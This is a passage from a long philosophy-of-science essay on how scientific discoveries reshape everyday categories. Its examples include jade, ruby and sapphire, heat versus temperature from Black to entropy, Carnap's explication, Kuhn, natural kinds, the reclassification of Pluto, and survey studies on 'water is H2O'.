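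Hughes had a small practical test of this in April 2012, after buying white pebbles with two companions in a Guangzhou market. The price was suspiciously low, so they sent the pebbles to laboratories. Several were glass, with a specific gravity of 2.53 against 2.95 for the nephrite. Nobody suggested that the glass was a third kind of jade. The buyers were sure the pebbles were fakes well before X-ray diffraction showed what they were made of. So looking like jade isn't enough to make something jade. But a description of jade could also include density and toughness, and people treat manufactured imitations more harshly than they might treat an unfamiliar natural stone.

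*Fei cui* is a better test because it turned out to contain minerals other than jadeite. In 1984 the gemologist Ouyang Chiu Mei found kosmochlor in it, a pyroxene with chromium where jadeite has aluminium. Researchers later found pieces in which the main mineral was kosmochlor or another pyroxene, omphacite. Dealers still sell these as *fei cui*, and testing guidelines in Hong Kong and mainland China don't require laboratories to determine their detailed composition.

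Liu and colleagues defend the guidelines, partly because they think stricter ones would be a barrier to trade. That argument is unsurprising, since jade businesses sponsored their book, but they also have a good technical one. Most tests reach only the surface of a carving, and the minerals grade into one another. Jadeite (NaAlSi₂O₆), for example, grades continuously into kosmochlor (NaCrSi₂O₆) as chromium replaces aluminium. It is therefore more accurate to describe jade as two families of rock, one mostly amphibole and the other mostly pyroxene, than as two minerals.

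The trade's reaction counts against the strict version of Putnam's view. It doesn't decide between LaPorte and the idea of an everyday kind, because these stones come from the same mines and often grow together in one piece. Gemologists have been stricter about stones from Xiuyan, in north-eastern China, where nephrite occurs right next to serpentine and a single carving may include both. By convention, gemologists outside China call only the nephrite part jade.

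### Ruby and sapphire

Jewellers have kept two names, ruby and sapphire, for what mineralogists treat as one mineral, which is the reverse of jade. The mineral is corundum, an aluminium oxide (Al₂O₃). Traces of chromium make it red, and iron with titanium makes it blue. The International Mineralogical Association, which rules on what counts as a mineral, doesn't count colour varieties as separate minerals, so it recognises corundum but not ruby. The Bangkok gem laboratory Lotus Gemology says in *From Fei Cui to Jadeite and Back* that it would write "red corundum" if it were a geology laboratory.

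LaPorte contrasts ruby with topaz. People first used "topaz" only for a yellow stone, and when they found blue stones with basically the same structure, they called those topaz too. They could have extended "ruby" to sapphire in the same way, but they didn't. The colour difference was easy to see in both cases, so it can't be the whole reason ruby and sapphire stayed separate.

Jewellers did adopt some of the science. They used to sell red spinel, a magnesium aluminium oxide, as ruby, but no longer do. The "Black Prince's Ruby" in the British Imperial State Crown is a spinel. A ruby now has to be corundum, a requirement from mineralogy that excludes spinel. It also has to be red, a requirement jewellers kept and which excludes sapphire.

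### Burning, rusting and breathing

Chemists have also grouped burning, rusting and breathing, which look unrelated, because all three use oxygen. In 1772 Antoine Lavoisier found that sulphur and phosphorus gain weight when they burn. Over the next few years he concluded that they, like metals heated in air, gain weight by taking up a gas, which he later named oxygen.

He then turned to animals. In the winter of 1782–83, Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace put a guinea pig in a container surrounded by ice and measured how much of the ice it melted. They compared this with the heat from burning enough charcoal to produce the same amount of carbon dioxide. The two figures roughly agreed, and they concluded that respiration is a slow combustion. In modern notation, with the water in rust left out:

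- Burning charcoal: C + O₂ → CO₂
- Rusting iron: 4Fe + 3O₂ → 2Fe₂O₃
- An animal using sugar: C₆H₁₂O₆ + 6O₂ → 6CO₂ + 6H₂O

Before Lavoisier, chemists who believed in phlogiston had already grouped these processes, because they thought that burning bodies, corroding metals and breathing animals all gave it off. But metals get heavier when they corrode, which they shouldn't do if they are losing something. Lavoisier's account explained the added weight and also predicted how much air should disappear. He wrongly thought that the reaction in animals happened in the lungs, whereas it happens in tissues all over the body, and breathing only supplies the oxygen. Chemists later extended "oxidation" to any loss of electrons, so sodium burning in chlorine counts even though no oxygen takes part.

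Everyday speech barely changed. People still say that wood burns and iron rusts, and the distinction is useful because burning usually needs a faster response. "Oxidation" is a more general term that covers both, and people could adopt it without having to give up the older words.

### When usage follows the science

Scientists adopted these new groupings because they explained more. Liu and colleagues describe how the two jades form. Nephrite grows where silica-rich fluids replace dolomite, or where serpentinite meets a silica-rich rock. Jadeite forms at high pressure and fairly low temperature, where one tectonic plate sinks beneath another. A geologist who finds jadeite in the ground can infer a good deal about what once happened there, but could not do so from a record that said only "jade". The word "jade" is good enough for a carver, who mostly needs to know that the stone is tough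 and will take a polish.

Money also matters, though it doesn't always preserve the older category. Hughes, Galibert and colleagues (2000), in *Burmese Jade*, rank Burmese jadeite second only to diamond in price. Its sellers had an obvious interest in using a name that the Chinese had honoured since antiquity. Sellers of red spinel had just as much interest in the name "ruby", but they lost it. The most likely explanation is that selling spinel as ruby cheats the buyer, whereas both jades are valuable in their own right. Buyers still need to know which jade they are getting, because white is the most expensive colour in Chinese nephrite and emerald green is the most expensive in *fei cui*. Sellers can tell them by adding a second word, such as "nephrite" or *fei cui*, and keep "jade" as the name for both.

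Visible difference seems to matter less than either. It helps people keep "ruby" and "sapphire" apart, but people also extended "topaz" to blue stones and called both white and vivid green carvings "jade". These cases are few, and philosophers picked most of them because they were puzzling, so we can't infer from them how often each factor decides what a stone is called.

Public usage also depends on whether anyone asks people to change it. The reviewer of LaPorte's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that experts persuaded people to stop calling whales fish but never encouraged them to change how they use "jade". No international body rules on the names of gems, though one does for minerals. Liu and colleagues are campaigning for gemologists to say *fei cui* instead of "jadeite", but this wouldn't split jade either, because they are content to go on calling the material jade.

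## How did heat and temperature become two concepts?

Jewellers can call two minerals "jade" because the difference doesn't affect most of what they do with them. Physicists couldn't use one concept for both heat and temperature, because it gives contradictory answers to simple questions. A 250 ml cup of water at 100 °C is hotter than a 150-litre bath at 40 °C, but the cup can melt only about 300 g of ice, while the bath can melt about 75 kg. Temperature measures how hot an object is, whatever its size. The amount of heat the object can give up also depends on its mass and what it is made of. Europeans had thermometers for about 150 years before anyone drew this distinction clearly.

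### The Accademia del Cimento

The Accademia del Cimento was a small group of experimenters who met in Florence between 1657 and 1667. Two Medici brothers were its patrons and also members. One of them, Grand Duke Ferdinand II, had invented a sealed thermometer, which, unlike earlier open ones, wasn't affected by changes in air pressure. According to Museo Galileo's *Thermometric scales of the Accademia del Cimento*, the alcohol in the group's usual weather thermometer stood at 13.5 degrees in melting ice and nearly always reached about 40 in the summer sun.

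In their main work on heat, the academicians made lukewarm water boil in a vacuum, observed that solids expand as they warm and that water expands as it freezes, and weighed hot and cold objects to find out whether heat has weight (Fenby, *Heat*, 1987).

The psychologists Marianne Wiser and Susan Carey argued in *When Heat and Temperature Were One* (1983) that these experimenters had a single concept, which they called degree of heat. It resembled temperature because a body with a greater degree of heat felt hotter, but it also resembled a quantity of heat because such a body could melt more ice. The experimenters thought that a hot or cold source acted on whatever was near it, with an effect that depended on the source's strength.

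Wiser and Carey based this partly on how the academicians read their thermometers. To measure temperature, you wait until the liquid stops moving and then read its level. The academicians more often recorded how fast or how far the liquid moved, and treated these as measures of the degree of heat too. They also related the degree of heat to mechanical effects such as expansion, but never related two thermal quantities to each other.

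Fenby describes a trial from 1667 that fits this reading. The academicians wanted to determine "the degree of heat that keeps tin melted", so they melted tin, added it to water and measured how much the water warmed. They seem to have been looking for a temperature, but the result depends on the amount of tin. By modern figures, a kilogram of tin at its melting point warms a kilogram of cool water by about 25 °C. Two kilograms warm it by nearly twice as much, though the tin is no hotter. This trial alone doesn't prove that the academicians conflated heat and temperature, because if they always used the same weights, they may have meant the warming only as a rough measure of hotness.

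Someone with a single concept for heat and temperature cannot ask whether a pound of mercury needs as much heat as a pound of water to warm by one degree, or how much heat enters melting ice while the thermometer reading stays constant. Both questions are about how one thermal quantity varies with another. The academicians had instruments good enough to investigate both questions, and their trial with tin was close to the method later chemists used to answer the first.

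Some evidence complicates Wiser and Carey's interpretation. The academicians noticed that a thermometer left in sunlight soon reaches a steady level, and explained that "it is getting just as much heat as is escaping". This treats heat as an amount that flows while the thermometer's level stays fixed, which is close to the modern distinction between heat and temperature. The academicians also disagreed about the nature of heat. Two were Aristotelians, while others explained heat by moving particles. Boschiero, in *Natural philosophical contention inside the Accademia del Cimento*, draws on their unpublished letters to argue that they designed experiments to support their own philosophical views. Attributing one theory of heat to the whole group is therefore risky. But they disagreed about what heat and cold are, not about how many thermal quantities there are to measure, so Wiser and Carey's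 main claim survives.

### Mercury and water

The confusion lasted well into the eighteenth century. The Dutch chemist Herman Boerhaave knew that objects left together in a room eventually give the same thermometer reading, and concluded that they hold the same amount of heat in every equal volume. His compatriot Pieter van Musschenbroek agreed that a cubic foot of gold contains as much heat as a cubic foot of air or feathers. In the lectures excerpted in *Joseph Black (1728-1799)*, the Scottish chemist Joseph Black called this "a very hasty view" that confused the quantity of heat with its "strength or intensity". Heat and temperature differ much as weight and density do, another pair that children often conflate. If we pour out half the water in a jug, the rest has half the weight and half the heat to give up, but the same density and temperature.

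Boerhaave already had evidence against his own view. He had asked the instrument maker Daniel Gabriel Fahrenheit to mix mercury and water at different temperatures. Black explained the result with an example. When equal volumes of water at 100 degrees and mercury at 150 are mixed, they settle at 120, rather than the 125 they would reach if both liquids were water. The mercury cools by 30 degrees and the water warms by only 20, yet the water gains exactly the heat that the mercury loses. Reaching 125 takes three measures of mercury to two of water.

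If equal volumes held equal heat, the mixture of mercury and water would have settled at 125. The rival view, that heat is proportional to the quantity of matter, was even further off. Mercury is more than 13 times as dense as water, so on that view the mixture should have settled close to the mercury's starting temperature. The Scottish doctor George Martine had also found that mercury in front of a fire warms almost twice as fast as an equal volume of water, although people who held the rival view expected it to warm 13 or 14 times more slowly. In 1760 Black realised that each substance has its own capacity for heat, and that the only way to find it is by experiment.

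In modern notation:

Q = mcΔT

Here Q is the heat that enters or leaves a body, m is its mass, and ΔT is its change in temperature. The specific heat, c, is the heat needed to warm one kilogram of a substance by one degree. It is about 4.19 kilojoules (kJ) for water and 0.14 kJ for mercury.

Suppose we mix 1 kg of mercury at 100 °C with 1 kg of water at 0 °C and no heat escapes. If the mixture settles at temperature T, the heat that the mercury loses equals the heat that the water gains:

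0.14 × (100 − T) = 4.19 × T

T = 14 ÷ 4.33 ≈ 3.2 °C

The mercury cools by almost 97 degrees, while the water warms by only about 3. Someone who thought the thermometer measured the quantity of heat would conclude that most of the mercury's heat had disappeared. If we distinguish heat from temperature, no heat is missing, because the mercury lost about 13.5 kJ and the water gained the same amount.

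The English chemist Henry Cavendish did similar experiments in London at about the same time. He wrote that one would naturally expect cold mercury to cool hot water as much as an equal quantity of equally cold water does. According to *After chemistry and electricity, heat*, a chapter of a biography of Cavendish, he found that matching the cooling effect of the cold water took about 31 times its weight in mercury. The modern figure is about 30.

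Black had to assume that the mercury lost as much heat as the water gained, which the thermometer doesn't show. This assumption let him measure heat separately from temperature and then ask how the two were related.

### Melting ice

Black also discovered that ice absorbs heat as it melts without getting warmer. He started from the familiar fact that snow takes weeks to melt. Chemists assumed that once ice reaches its melting point, a little more heat will melt all of it. Black pointed out that if this were true, a mild day would melt a winter's snow within minutes and cause terrible floods. Melting ice draws heat from everything around it, as anyone who touches it can feel, but the water that runs off is no warmer than the ice.

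Fahrenheit had found the same effect in reverse. He cooled water several degrees below its freezing point without freezing it, and when he shook the glass, ice formed at once and the thermometer rose to the freezing point. Fenby reports that Black's explanation was that the water gave out this heat as it froze. Black called it latent heat because it is in the water but doesn't show on a thermometer.

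Black and his students measured the heat needed to melt ice in more than one way. They hung equal masses of ice and ice-cold water in a warm room. The water warmed by about 14 °F an hour, and the ice took about ten hours to melt. If both took in heat at the same rate, melting the ice took enough heat to warm the same mass of water by 140 °F. They also mixed equal masses of ice and boiling water, and the mixture settled at 50 °F. The boiling water had cooled by 162 °F and the melted ice had warmed by only 18 °F, so the heat that melted the ice would have warmed the same mass of water by 144 °F. The average of Black's results is within about 2% of the modern value.

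In modern notation, the heat needed to melt a mass m at its melting point is

Q = mL

where L is the latent heat, about 334 kJ per kilogram for ice. Suppose we put 1 kg of ice at 0 °C into 1 kg of water at 80 °C. As the water cools to 0 °C, it gives up

1 × 4.19 × 80 ≈ 335 kJ

and the ice needs 334 kJ to melt. The hot water therefore gives up almost exactly enough heat to melt all the ice, and we end with 2 kg of water at about 0 °C. Black did this experiment with water at 176 °F, which is 80 °C, and found that the result was "no hotter than water just ready to freeze".

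A defender of the single concept might have explained the mercury, but not the ice, by giving each substance a weight, so that a degree in mercury counted for a thirtieth of a degree in water. The ice takes in 334 kJ without changing temperature, and no weight can turn zero degrees into 334 kJ. A single concept would have to cover two incompatible answers, because the ice gained no heat if "heat" means what the thermometer shows, but a great deal if it means what the hot water lost.

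Black's former assistant William Irvine tried to keep heat and temperature as closely connected as possible. He proposed that a body's total heat equals its capacity multiplied by its temperature above absolute zero, the point at which it would contain no heat. On this theory, ice absorbs heat as it melts only because water has a greater capacity than ice, and dividing the latent heat by the difference between the two capacities gives the distance from the melting point down to absolute zero. Two of Irvine's contemporaries calculated absolute zero to be about −1400 °F and −1500 °F, and took the agreement as support for the theory. Fenby explains that the agreement was a coincidence, since a 5% error in the ratio of the capacities changes the answer by about 30%. With modern values, Irvine's rule puts absolute zero at about −160 °C, over a hundred degrees too high.

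Johan Carl Wilcke discovered latent heat independently of Black in Sweden, and according to Le Moyne College, others had realised before Black that materials differ in their capacity for heat. Black worked out the main ideas from other people's experiments before measuring anything himself. His contribution was to explain why the readings that had puzzled his predecessors were to be expected if heat and temperature are different things.

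### From thermometers to entropy

Black didn't claim to know what heat was. Some of his contemporaries thought it was a fluid and others thought it was the motion of particles. In the middle of the nineteenth century, James Joule showed that a given amount of mechanical work always produces the same amount of heat, and physicists concluded that heat was a form of energy.

They could then say what a thermometer responds to. In a gas, the average energy with which molecules move from place to place is proportional to temperature:

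average of ½mv² = (3/2)kT

Here m is the mass of a molecule, v is its speed, k is Boltzmann's constant, and T is the temperature counted from absolute zero, −273.15 °C. Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, compares this definition with the earlier one, which defined temperature as the property that thermometers measure and that bodies in contact come to share. Physicists still believed both things about temperature and could now explain them. James Clerk Maxwell showed that when two gases mix, collisions tend to even out the average energies of their molecules. A thermometer works because the average energy of its molecules comes to match that of the molecules in the body it touches.

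The kinetic definition also gave meaning to ratios of temperature. Air at 20 °C is 293 kelvins above absolute zero and air at 40 °C is 313, so the molecules in the warmer air have only about 7% more energy, not twice as much.

A still more general definition came from the study of steam engines. In 1854 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined the ratio of two temperatures by the heat that an ideal engine takes in at one and gives out at the other. For example, an ideal engine that takes in 400 joules at 400 kelvins and gives out 300 joules at 300 kelvins turns the remaining 100 joules into work. Heat divided by temperature is the same at both ends, 1 joule per kelvin. Rudolf Clausius named the quantity that passes through the engine in this way entropy, and Ludwig Boltzmann later explained what it was. A gas that looks the same from outside can have its molecules arranged in a vast number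 of ways, g, and its entropy is

S = k log g

Physicists can then define temperature by how much a body's entropy increases when it gains a little energy at constant volume:

1/T = dS/dE

A body is cold if its entropy increases a lot for each joule it gains. If one joule passes from a body at 400 kelvins to a body at 300, the first loses 1/400 of a unit of entropy and the second gains 1/300, so the total rises. We should expect heat to flow in this direction because overwhelmingly more arrangements have higher entropy. The flow stops when the temperatures are equal, because moving another joule would then make no difference to the total.

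The kinetic definition follows as a special case. For a simple gas of N molecules with total energy E, the number of arrangements is proportional to E raised to the power 3N/2. So

S = (3/2)Nk log E + constant

1/T = dS/dE = 3Nk/(2E)

E/N = (3/2)kT

which is the earlier equation for the average energy of a molecule.

The entropy definition also covers things that have no molecules. An 1892 encyclopedia quoted by Norsen called the phrase "temperature of space" meaningless, because only matter could have a temperature. Physicists now assign a temperature of about 2.7 kelvins to the radiation that fills space. They also assign negative temperatures to some unusual systems, such as certain collections of atomic nuclei in a magnetic field. These systems can hold only a limited amount of energy, and near the limit, adding more reduces the number of possible arrangements. Average kinetic energy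 can't be negative, so physicists had to give up the kinetic definition here, but they kept the rule that energy flows from hotter to colder. A system with a negative temperature gives energy to any body with a positive one, so it counts as hotter.

Metrologists also redefined the kelvin in 2019 by fixing the value of Boltzmann's constant. They chose a value that left ordinary thermometer readings unchanged. The UK's National Physical Laboratory calls the redefinition historic in *Kelvin redefinition is powering the future of temperature science*.

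### Did the concept of temperature change?

Norsen argues that the concept of temperature has kept the same meaning since the seventeenth century, when people formed it because thermometer readings conflicted with what they felt. In 1615, for instance, Galileo's friend Sagredo found that well water is warmer in summer than in winter, though it feels the opposite. People learned that how warm a thing feels depends not only on its temperature but also on other factors, such as its material and how fast it moves past the hand. Later physicists discovered more about the same property and updated the definition, but Norsen holds that a concept's meaning is the things it refers to, including what nobody yet knows about them. On this view, Black and the twentieth-century physicist Max Planck meant the same thing by "temperature".

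The philosopher Paul Feyerabend had used the same history to argue for incommensurability. In classical thermodynamics heat never flows by itself from cold to hot, but statistical physics allows it very rarely, so he concluded that the two theories have different concepts of temperature. Norsen replies that the theories disagree about a law of heat flow, and that they can do so only if they mean the same thing by "temperature". This is a good reply to Feyerabend, who took a concept's meaning to be its definition. It is less effective against Carey's account, on which a concept can keep referring to the same things while its core, the property that explains its other properties, changes. For temperature, that property was first what thermometers measure, then molecular motion, and then the relation between entropy and energy.

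Norsen's date for the origin of the concept is harder to defend. Norsen grants that forming it probably required people to distinguish temperature from heat, and that Black completed this distinction only in the mid-eighteenth century. But Norsen also says that people in the seventeenth century meant exactly what physicists mean today. If Wiser and Carey are right about the Accademia del Cimento, at least some of the best experimenters of that century meant something different.

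McCaskey (2020), in *History of 'temperature'*, traces the word's meaning from medieval times and finds that the invention of the thermometer had little impact on the concept. "Temperature" used to mean a mixture or balance, as of metals in an alloy or of hot and cold in the air, and for a long time people did not think of thermometer readings as temperatures. In the 1750s and 1760s, the *Pennsylvania Gazette* would report that the liquor in a thermometer had risen thirty degrees, but not that the temperature had. By 1785 it was giving sixty or seventy degrees as a "proper temperature" for adding rennet to milk. McCaskey thinks the invention mattered much less than two later developments, Fahrenheit's reliable thermometers and Thomson's work to make the degree a true unit of measure.

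Norsen and McCaskey disagree less than they seem to, because a history of the word can't settle when people first had the concept. They do disagree about measurement. Norsen thinks Thomson's scale added almost nothing to anyone's understanding of what temperature is, since people need the concept before they can look for better ways to measure it. McCaskey thinks the concept matured through increasingly sophisticated kinds of measurement.

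Sherry (2011), in *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement*, argues that Black's work around 1760 made it possible to treat temperature as a quantity. Earlier instruments could only rank things as hotter or colder, much as the Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness without making each step the same size. Mixing experiments suggest how this changed, because if equal amounts of water at 20 and 60 degrees settle at 40, the thermometer's steps appear to be equal. Fenby reports that Black and others tested mercury thermometers in this way and that the thermometers passed, though some other liquids would have failed. The test wasn't conclusive, because it assumes that water needs the same heat for every degree, and nobody could check that without a thermometer they already trusted. As late as 1802, the French chemist Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac wrote that the relation between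 degrees and quantities of heat was still unknown.

Norsen dates the change a century later than Sherry does, because only kinetic theory made it meaningful to say that one temperature is twice another. Sherry's date is reasonable if temperature needs only a scale with equal steps to count as a quantity, but Norsen's is better if the scale also needs a true zero.

Norsen's argument for continuity is about temperature, but Black's concept of heat changed more. Black and most of his contemporaries thought that bodies contain heat and exchange it without creating or destroying any. In 1798 Count Rumford reported that friction could produce heat apparently without limit, and Joule's work later showed that energy, rather than heat, is conserved. Physicists now say that a body contains internal energy, and reserve "heat" for energy that passes between bodies because their temperatures differ. Fenby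 remarks that much eighteenth-century writing on heat becomes decidedly modern if one replaces "heat" with "energy".

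## Are the new boundaries discovered or decided?

Joseph Black measured how much heat melting ice absorbs, and he could not have chosen a different answer. Astronomers, by contrast, voted on a definition of "planet" in August 2006, and the one they adopted excluded Pluto. Philosophers disagree about which case a typical revision more closely resembles. They disagree partly about whether the world has divisions that every good classification must follow, and partly about whether words like "fish" and "planet" applied to a definite set of things before scientists investigated.

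### Did the word already have an answer?

Until the 1970s, most philosophers thought that "tiger" applies to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it, such as "large striped cat with four legs". Saul Kripke objected that speakers could be wrong about all of it. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (Devitt and Porter, 2021) retells his example, in which we discover that the animals we call tigers have three legs and no stripes, and that an optical illusion has fooled everyone. Kripke thought "tiger" would still refer to them.

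Kripke's alternative, the causal theory of reference, was much like Putnam's account of "water", on which a word applies to whatever has the same underlying nature as our samples. Later speakers pick up the word from earlier ones and need only intend to use it the same way. On this theory, chemists who found that water is H₂O discovered what "water" had applied to all along.

If samples fix what a word refers to, scientists with different theories can still disagree about the same thing, much as Norsen argued for "temperature".

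As LaPorte describes this tradition, its supporters hold that earlier speakers were wrong to call whales fish and that scientists corrected them. But the theory doesn't clearly support that. Suppose people attached "fish" to salmon, sharks and lungfish, and an animal's underlying nature is its ancestry. Every clade that includes all three also includes whales, so the earlier speakers would have been right to call whales fish.

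Another difficulty is that any sample belongs to many kinds at once. When Henry Fairfield Osborn named *Tyrannosaurus rex* in 1905, his fossil was also a dinosaur, an animal and a big thing. The name doesn't apply to all big things because Osborn specified that he was naming a species. Biologists still name species by designating a specimen and storing it where others can examine it, but nobody did anything similar for "fish" or "jade".

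Putnam later distanced himself from Kripke's belief in essences, the properties a thing must have to belong to its kind. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that without essences, Putnam can't support his claim that the liquid on Twin Earth isn't water.

LaPorte accepts a version of the causal theory but denies that it makes every word precise. Scientists often learn that the samples belong to several kinds, any of which the word could name, and then settle on one. Philosophers call this precisification. On this view, zoologists made "whales are not fish" true by refining the word.

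The review of LaPorte's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives an example. Biologists before Darwin took a species to include all the relatives of its members. If all living things are related, this condition leaves only one species. Biologists could have accepted that conclusion and denied that any species had ever evolved into another, but they dropped the condition instead. The evidence for common descent didn't force this choice, but it was an easy one because a word that applied equally to every living thing would have been useless to them.

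Other choices were less clear-cut, and people made opposite choices for whales and jade. LaPorte also thinks scientists generally tend to remove vagueness from words. The reviewer doubts this, and sees no benefit in persuading the public that birds are dinosaurs.

### Carnap on choosing well

Rudolf Carnap assumed that people choose their concepts and asked what makes a choice good. He used the term explication for replacing an unclear concept with a more exact one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, he wanted the new concept to meet four criteria, each a matter of degree:

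- Similarity: it should preserve the intended uses of the old concept.
- Exactness: it should belong to a clear and precise language.
- Fruitfulness: it should help people state laws or connect with established theories.
- Simplicity: it should be as simple as the other criteria allow.

Carnap allowed a new concept to depart far from the old one if that made it more useful, and whales were one of his examples. He thought the everyday concept of fish had clearly included whales, whereas LaPorte thinks it left open whether they were fish. The English evidence, such as Goldsmith's list of fishes, favours Carnap.

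Carnap also explicated a concept of his own trade, confirmation. Scientists say that a theory is well confirmed by the known data, and also that a new experiment confirmed a hypothesis. The philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that if we combine several plausible principles about confirmation, every statement confirms every other. Carnap's solution was to distinguish two concepts. Write P(H) for the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence, and P(H | E) for its probability given the evidence. Then

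- E absolutely confirms H if P(H | E) is above some threshold, such as 0.9.
- E incrementally confirms H if P(H | E) > P(H).

Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. For someone who tests positive,

P(disease | positive) = (0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

A result that raises the probability of a disease from 1% to 15% confirms the disease incrementally, but the person is still probably healthy. Some of Hempel's principles hold for one concept of confirmation and some for the other, and the paradox depends on conflating the two. Having a single concept of confirmation is much like having a single concept for both heat and temperature.

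The philosopher Peter Strawson complained that explication changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many such problems exist only because everyday language is imprecise, so we lose nothing when they disappear. This is a good defence of his explication of confirmation, but a weaker one of using a zoologist's concept in a case like *Maurice v. Judd*, which depended on what legislators had meant.

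Carnap didn't think any explication was the correct one. Two people can explicate the same concept differently for different purposes, and we can still ask which works better for a given purpose.

### Kuhn on whole systems of categories

Carnap replaced concepts one at a time, but Thomas Kuhn thought that in a scientific revolution several have to change together. In Ptolemy's astronomy, the planets were the bodies that wander against the fixed stars, including the Sun and Moon but not the Earth. After Copernicus, the Earth was a planet, the Sun was a star and the Moon was a satellite. Kuhn thought the category of planet itself had changed. Magnus (2012), in *Scientific enquiry and natural kinds*, points out that a follower of Kripke and Putnam can call the change a discovery, because the Earth had always been the same kind of thing as Mars.

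Kuhn argued that we can't add Copernicus's category of planets to the old vocabulary alongside Ptolemy's. Both categories include Mars, but only Ptolemy's includes the Sun and only Copernicus's includes the Earth. Kuhn held that two kinds in the same vocabulary can overlap only if one contains the other, as mammals contain dogs. Otherwise, we would have two sets of expectations about anything that belonged to both, and they might conflict.

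Ptolemy's and Copernicus's categories of planet conflict, because Ptolemy's planets orbit the Earth and Copernicus's orbit the Sun, and Mars can't orbit both. But Kuhn's rule against overlapping categories is too strict for some other cases. The everyday category of fish and the clade of lungfish and land vertebrates both include lungfish, and each has members the other lacks. A biologist can still use both categories without forming contradictory expectations about lungfish.

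Some philosophers have inferred from arguments like Kuhn's that scientists can't choose rationally between rival theories, because the theories' supporters mean different things by the same words. LaPorte agrees that scientists change the meanings of their words, but argues that science still makes progress. People who classify Mars differently can still predict where it will be tonight and check.

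### Several real groupings

Plato compared good classification to carving an animal at its joints. Magnus objects that a butcher has only one aim, while scientists may describe the same pig as made up of molecules, cells or metabolic systems. Each description follows real divisions, and none is more natural than the others. On this pluralist view, several groupings of the same things can be real and matter for different purposes.

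Pluralists need a way to avoid counting every useful label as a natural kind. Magnus counts a category as natural for a field if researchers succeed with it and couldn't have succeeded without it. Only some species of *Anopheles* mosquito carry malaria, so people who study the disease have to distinguish them from other mosquitoes. Marine biologists may report the brand of camera they used to film a worm, but another brand would have worked as well, so camera brand isn't a natural kind for marine biology.

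The philosopher Richard Boyd thought that a grouping supports many predictions when causes hold its cluster of properties together. Tigers resemble one another because they interbreed, share ancestors and develop in similar ways, but a tiger born without stripes is still a tiger.

Boyd's account became attractive partly because essences had worked badly for species. Philosophers had trouble finding a genetic essence for a species because its members vary genetically. Slater, in *Less Work for Theories Natural Kinds*, describes how T. E. Wilkerson kept essences but gave up the idea that species are natural kinds, accepting that some natural kinds might have only one member. Boyd's clusters are much closer to the groups that biologists study than Wilkerson's kinds are.

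On Boyd's account, jadeite is a better kind than jade, which includes both jadeite and nephrite, because the causes that make both minerals tough explain little else that they share. The causes determine which properties occur together, and people decide which of those properties they care about.

### Pluto

Astronomers had faced a problem like Pluto's once before. In 1801 they found Ceres between Mars and Jupiter, roughly where a numerical rule had led them to expect a planet. They found three similar bodies in the next six years, and some people called all four planets. William Herschel proposed the name "asteroid" instead. By the end of the century astronomers had found hundreds, and according to Magnus they had long since stopped counting them as planets.

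Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto in 1930 while searching for a large planet whose gravity was supposed to explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Pluto was far too small to cause them, and estimates of its mass kept falling. From 1992, astronomers found many other bodies beyond Neptune, in a region called the Kuiper Belt. One of them, Eris, is 27% more massive than Pluto, so it was hard to justify calling Pluto a planet but not Eris.

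The International Astronomical Union (IAU) then adopted a definition for our solar system with three conditions. A planet must

- orbit the Sun,
- be massive enough for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and
- have "cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit".

Pluto fails only the last condition, and so do Ceres and Eris. The IAU calls such bodies dwarf planets.

The astronomer David Weintraub objected that Jupiter shares its orbit with thousands of asteroids, so it might fail too. Magnus replies that these asteroids gather around two points, 60 degrees ahead of Jupiter and 60 degrees behind it, where the combined gravity of Jupiter and the Sun can hold them. Their position is evidence that Jupiter dominates its orbit. Pluto crosses Neptune's orbit, but Neptune's gravity keeps Pluto orbiting the Sun exactly twice for every three orbits Neptune makes, so they never collide. In both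 cases the planet's gravity explains how the smaller bodies move. Magnus suggests a simpler definition with the same effect, on which a planet is a body other than a star that is massive enough to dominate its orbit around a star.

Many planetary scientists rejected the IAU's last condition. They study surfaces, interiors and atmospheres, which depend more on a body's size and composition than on what else is near its orbit. Alan Stern, who led NASA's New Horizons mission to Pluto, was a prominent critic. In 2017 Kirby Runyon, Stern and others proposed counting any body as a planet if it is large enough to be round but has never been large enough for nuclear fusion. Under their definition, Pluto, Eris and our Moon are all planets, and the solar system has more than a hundred planets.

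Philip Metzger and other critics also dispute the history, arguing that astronomers kept calling asteroids planets until the 1950s and stopped because they had learned more about how asteroids differ from larger planets, not because there were so many asteroids. If the critics are right, Ceres is a poor precedent for excluding Pluto merely because it has many neighbours.

The causal theory doesn't settle the dispute over Pluto. Even if an early astronomer had pointed at Mars and named that kind of thing a planet, we would still have to ask whether Pluto is that kind of thing. Planets share no composition that could settle this, since Mars is rocky and Jupiter is mostly gas. LaPorte's account fits much better, because astronomers knew Pluto's size and orbit, but the old meaning of "planet" didn't determine which of these mattered.

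Magnus points out that no scientifically useful definition of "planet" would have kept the familiar nine. A category that includes Mars and Pluto also includes Eris and Ceres, and one that excludes Eris and Ceres because they don't dominate their orbits also excludes Pluto. Astronomers discovered that the old list was not a good category, and then had to decide which of the better ones to call "planets". A pluralist can accept both the IAU's category, which is useful for explaining orbits, and the critics' category, which is useful for explaining geology.

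### What ordinary speakers say

Putnam expected people to agree that the liquid on Twin Earth isn't water. Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, recruited 600 people online to test this. Each participant read about something that looked and behaved just like water, gold or a tiger but had a different underlying nature, or about something that differed in appearance as well. They could say that it was a member of the kind, that it wasn't, or that there was a sense in which it was but also a sense in which it was "not truly" one. Tobia and colleagues analysed the 391 who correctly answered both questions checking that they had understood the story. These are the answers about the look-alikes:

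| Look-alike of | Is a member | Is not a member | Is in one sense, isn't in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 21% | 25% | 54% |
| Gold | 6% | 26% | 68% |
| Tiger | 21% | 37% | 42% |

When the liquid also looked different from water, 81% said simply that it wasn't water. In another experiment, 456 participants were more willing to count the look-alikes as members of the category when a town's rule was at issue than when a university science department needed samples. Tobia and colleagues found the same difference for genetically modified salmon, both among 150 people online and among 193 graduate students, mostly from Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale.

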